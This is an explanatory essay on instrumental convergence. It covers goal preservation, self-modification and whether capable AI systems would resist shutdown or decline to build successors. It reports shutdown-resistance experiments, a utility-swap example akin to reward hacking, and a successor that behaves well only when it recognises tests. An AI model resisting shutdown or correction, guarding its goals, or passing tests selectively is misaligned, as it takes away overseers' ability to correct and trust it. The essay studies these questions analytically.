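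Better reasoners are more likely to notice such opportunities, so this method of prediction becomes more useful as intelligence rises. But it can show only that an AI will seek resources, for example, not how it will seek them. An AI might also forgo a generally useful goal if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Similarly, an AI with a reliable adviser might see little point in becoming more intelligent.

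Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, tests the thesis by asking what agents would do if their desires were picked at random. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he finds biases rather than guarantees, including a bias towards keeping one's desires and another towards choices that leave more options open. For example, suppose one choice keeps nine of ten possible outcomes available and the other leads straight to the tenth. If the agent's favourite is equally likely to be any of the ten, it will make the first choice 90% of the time. If the choices lead to six outcomes and four, the figure is only 60%. Real AIs don't get their goals at random, so their training could strengthen or cancel such a bias.

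Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an AI may have several final goals. If it wants both to finish its work and to respect people's wishes, resisting being switched off would serve the first goal but go against the second. We can't predict whether it would resist without knowing how much it cares about each. Heylighen likewise objects that the scary scenarios assume a single overriding goal.

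The evidence of self-preservation in existing models is weaker than it first looks. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to let the shutdown happen. The behaviour also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. A model that valued its own survival would have had more reason to resist after hearing that, so these models were probably just trying to finish the maths.

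### Would an AI protect its goals?

An AI that wants to make paperclips will probably make more of them if it still wants to next year. Bostrom therefore expects most agents to resist changes to their final goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) observes that such an agent would judge any replacement goal by the goal it already has.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. They imagine an AI that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that would give it a new utility function, one that awards full marks whatever happens. Suppose it has ten games left, and would win six if it kept trying and none if it stopped caring. Whether it uses the command depends on how it judges the future:

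| How the AI judges the future | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it changes its goal |
|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, knowing that it would stop trying | 6 | 0 |
| By whatever goal it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| By its present goal, without realising that it would play differently | 6 | 6 |

The first AI refuses, the second uses the command, and the third is indifferent. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only in the first kind of agent. The second may plan just as well as the first, so intelligence alone doesn't make a mind protect its goals.

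Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent can let itself lose a goal without ever failing to take the means to a goal it has at the time. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day as planned and stops on the second because she no longer wants a blue wall. Southan grants, in *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but denies that giving it up is irrational.

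A critic replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and decides not to press the button. This seems right if her goal is for the wall to end up blue, whatever she wants by then. Southan answers that failing at a goal doesn't matter once you no longer have it. He accepts that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons, and claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't require it to. So anyone who predicts that an AI will protect its goals has to consider what kind of goals it has, not just how intelligent it is.

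Bostrom allows several exceptions himself:

- An AI might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it.
- Others might care what goals it has, which could give it a reason to please or frustrate them.
- It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- It might drop part of a complicated goal that takes up a lot of memory and hardly ever affects a decision.

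Olle Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) adds a case in which a stronger AI captures a paperclip-making AI and orders it, under threat, to care about preserving ecosystems instead. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the paperclip-making AI's own goal gives it a reason to give up that goal.

All of this assumes that an AI can tell its goals apart from its abilities, so that it can improve its abilities without changing its goals. That is easy to imagine in a program with a separate utility function, but whatever goals a language model has are spread across the same billions of parameters as its knowledge.

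### Correcting flaws by one's own standards

An AI with a mess of conflicting drives couldn't protect them all. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that can rewrite itself will remove its flaws, but according to "its current conception of what counts as a 'flaw'". A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined may simply become more dangerous. When two of an AI's drives conflict, its other drives will decide which one wins, and those may be just as strange.

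Self-modification could also undo any progress an AI's designers had made. An AI might start with something like human curiosity, notice that it could calculate the value of new information more efficiently, and delete the curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect greater ability to change an AI's goals, but not to improve them. They treat goals and abilities as separable in the sense that intelligence doesn't supply better standards, though it lets the AI remake itself by the standards it has.

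By the same reasoning, a model that cared a great deal about honesty would treat its own lapses as flaws and try to get rid of them, which could work in people's favour. Yudkowsky and Soares think a model is unlikely to start out with such values, because AIs lack the motives that human brains share. One of the main disputes is how far learning from human text makes up for that lack.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model tried out new versions in test conversations and could stop at any time. In each of the 54 runs, the model was asked to make itself better, asked to make itself happier, or given no goal. The two Claude models chose to stop in every run. GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs, and it reached version 101 in a run that Stroganov extended by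 hand. The themes of honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models' prompts, although the wording changed.

This isn't strong evidence that a model's values would survive a real redesign. Each model's parameters stayed the same throughout, so the same trained system wrote every version of its prompt. Stroganov also measured the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved.

### Declining to become more intelligent

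An AI that wants to keep its goals but doesn't know how to pass them on could instead stay as it is. Salib, a law professor, thinks most AIs capable of improving themselves would choose this, for the same reason that people fear machines more capable than themselves.

He imagines an AI that its makers rewarded for producing paperclips, but which learned to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster, and comes to value casting. The makers would see the successor as an improvement, but the first AI would see a disaster, because casting uses up metal it could have bent. Copying the reward doesn't pass on the first AI's goal, because the two were never quite the same. To pass on its real goal, the first AI would have to find that goal among its own parameters, which is the same problem human researchers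 face when they study it.

Salib expects AIs to understand this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later be able to do so safely. He thinks each step is harder than the last, since most people can grasp the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will stall for a while at about the human level, at least if the AIs have any influence over it. Developers decide when to train the next model, so continued progress wouldn't prove him wrong.

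His conclusion depends on how much the AI has to gain. Let $v_0$ be how much of its goal it can achieve as it is, $v_1$ how much a more capable successor with the same goal would achieve, and $p$ the probability that the successor does have the same goal. If a successor with a different goal would achieve none of it, creating one is worthwhile when

$p > \dfrac{v_0}{v_1}$

If the successor would do twice as well, the AI should go ahead only if $p$ is above 50%. If it would do a thousand times as well, 0.1% is enough. An AI with a modest goal would probably refuse, but one that wanted to fill the galaxy with bent metal might take the risk. Bostrom expects an agent with nearly unlimited goals to value greater intelligence very highly if it could become the first superintelligence. The AI would do better still to wait until it could align its successor, but its developers might replace it first.

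Salib accepts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that goals and abilities can vary independently across possible minds, so he thinks an AI can't assume that a smarter successor will share its goals. He also assumes that present training methods can't raise a system's abilities while holding its goals fixed, which would make it hard for an AI to train a more capable successor with the same goals.

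### Do values survive further training?

Developers already face this problem whenever they train a new model. In 2026 several groups looked at what carries over.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) studied how the safety of models' behavior changes from one version to the next by trying to get harmful answers out of eight releases from four model families. Between the earlier and later releases, the success rate of these attempts rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. The GPT figure combines an 18% rise for attempts that included images with a 4% fall for those that used only text. Claude's answers remained the least harmful and Pixtral's the most, so a family's earlier release was a better guide to its later rank than to its exact score. A change in the success rate needn't reflect a change in values, because a model that follows complicated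 instructions better may also be easier to trick.

How much further training changes a model's alignment seems to depend on the kind of training. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) trained four models further in two subject areas. When the models learned by imitating example answers, their alignment test scores changed substantially and unevenly. When they learned from rewards for answers that a program could check, they became more accurate at the task, but their alignment scores moved by only 1.53 percentage points on average. This is close to a direct test of whether a mind can become more able and keep its character, and the result suggests that a mind can do so when the gain is small and limited to one subject. The average could still hide a large change on a single measure.

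A model can also pass traits to a new model trained on its output. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave a model a trait, had it write lists of numbers, filtered the lists, and trained another model on them, repeating the process for ten generations. How often the trait showed in behaviour fell by about 14% per generation up to the fifth and 7% per generation after that, which would leave about 38% of the first generation's rate by the tenth. A measurement of the trait inside the network fell more slowly, leaving about 77%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and these models weren't becoming more capable. But if the result holds more widely, a developer who tested only behaviour could conclude that a trait had nearly gone when much of it was still there.

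### A well-behaved model and its successor

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests on a model, and it behaves well in every one. If the tests are independent and typical of real use, the model's failure rate is probably below 0.3%, since a model that failed that often would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. The company then trains a much more capable successor. How much evidence do the old model's results provide about the new one?

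Someone who thinks goals are independent of intelligence wouldn't expect a successor's extra ability to change its goals, but would ask how its training had changed. An experiment that varied capability and training separately would support this view if values followed the training. Even a successor with the same goals might behave differently, because it would have new options. Bostrom warns that an AI which cooperates only because cooperation serves its goals would stop once something else served them better. The company could therefore rely on the old results where the successor can do no more than the old model, provided the training was similar. It should focus new tests on what only the successor can do.

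If the obliqueness thesis is right, the successor's values should shift as it understands more. For example, a model that learned not to harm people might start to count letting them make a bad decision as harm. The best evidence for this would be models with the same training that apply the same principle differently as they become more capable. A model that kept exactly the same priorities through a large change in its concepts would be evidence against the thesis. The company should repeat the old tests and add cases in which a word like "harm" could mean several things. It should give the earlier results less weight when the jump in ability is bigger.

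A believer in convergence expects the successor to resemble other models of similar ability, regardless of what its predecessor was like. On this view, the old model's record matters less than how the most capable models from other companies behave. Evidence that differences in post-training still affected the values of the most capable models would count against the view. Salib notes that if intelligence led AIs to universal moral truths, they would become aligned to those truths without anyone's effort. The company would still have reason to run the new tests, because it wouldn't know whether the successor was intelligent enough for this to have happened, or whether the values it was converging on were good for people.

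So the company has reason to test again whichever view is true. A second clean record should reassure it less if the successor can recognise tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the successor's values have changed, and that it would misbehave in 5% of tests if they have and 0.1% if they haven't. If it passes 100 new tests, the chance that its values have changed falls to less than 0.1%. But if a successor with changed values would recognise every test and behave well, the chance stays at roughly 10%. The company would then learn more from watching the successor in ordinary use, or from measuring its internal activity, than from another thousand tests of the same kind.
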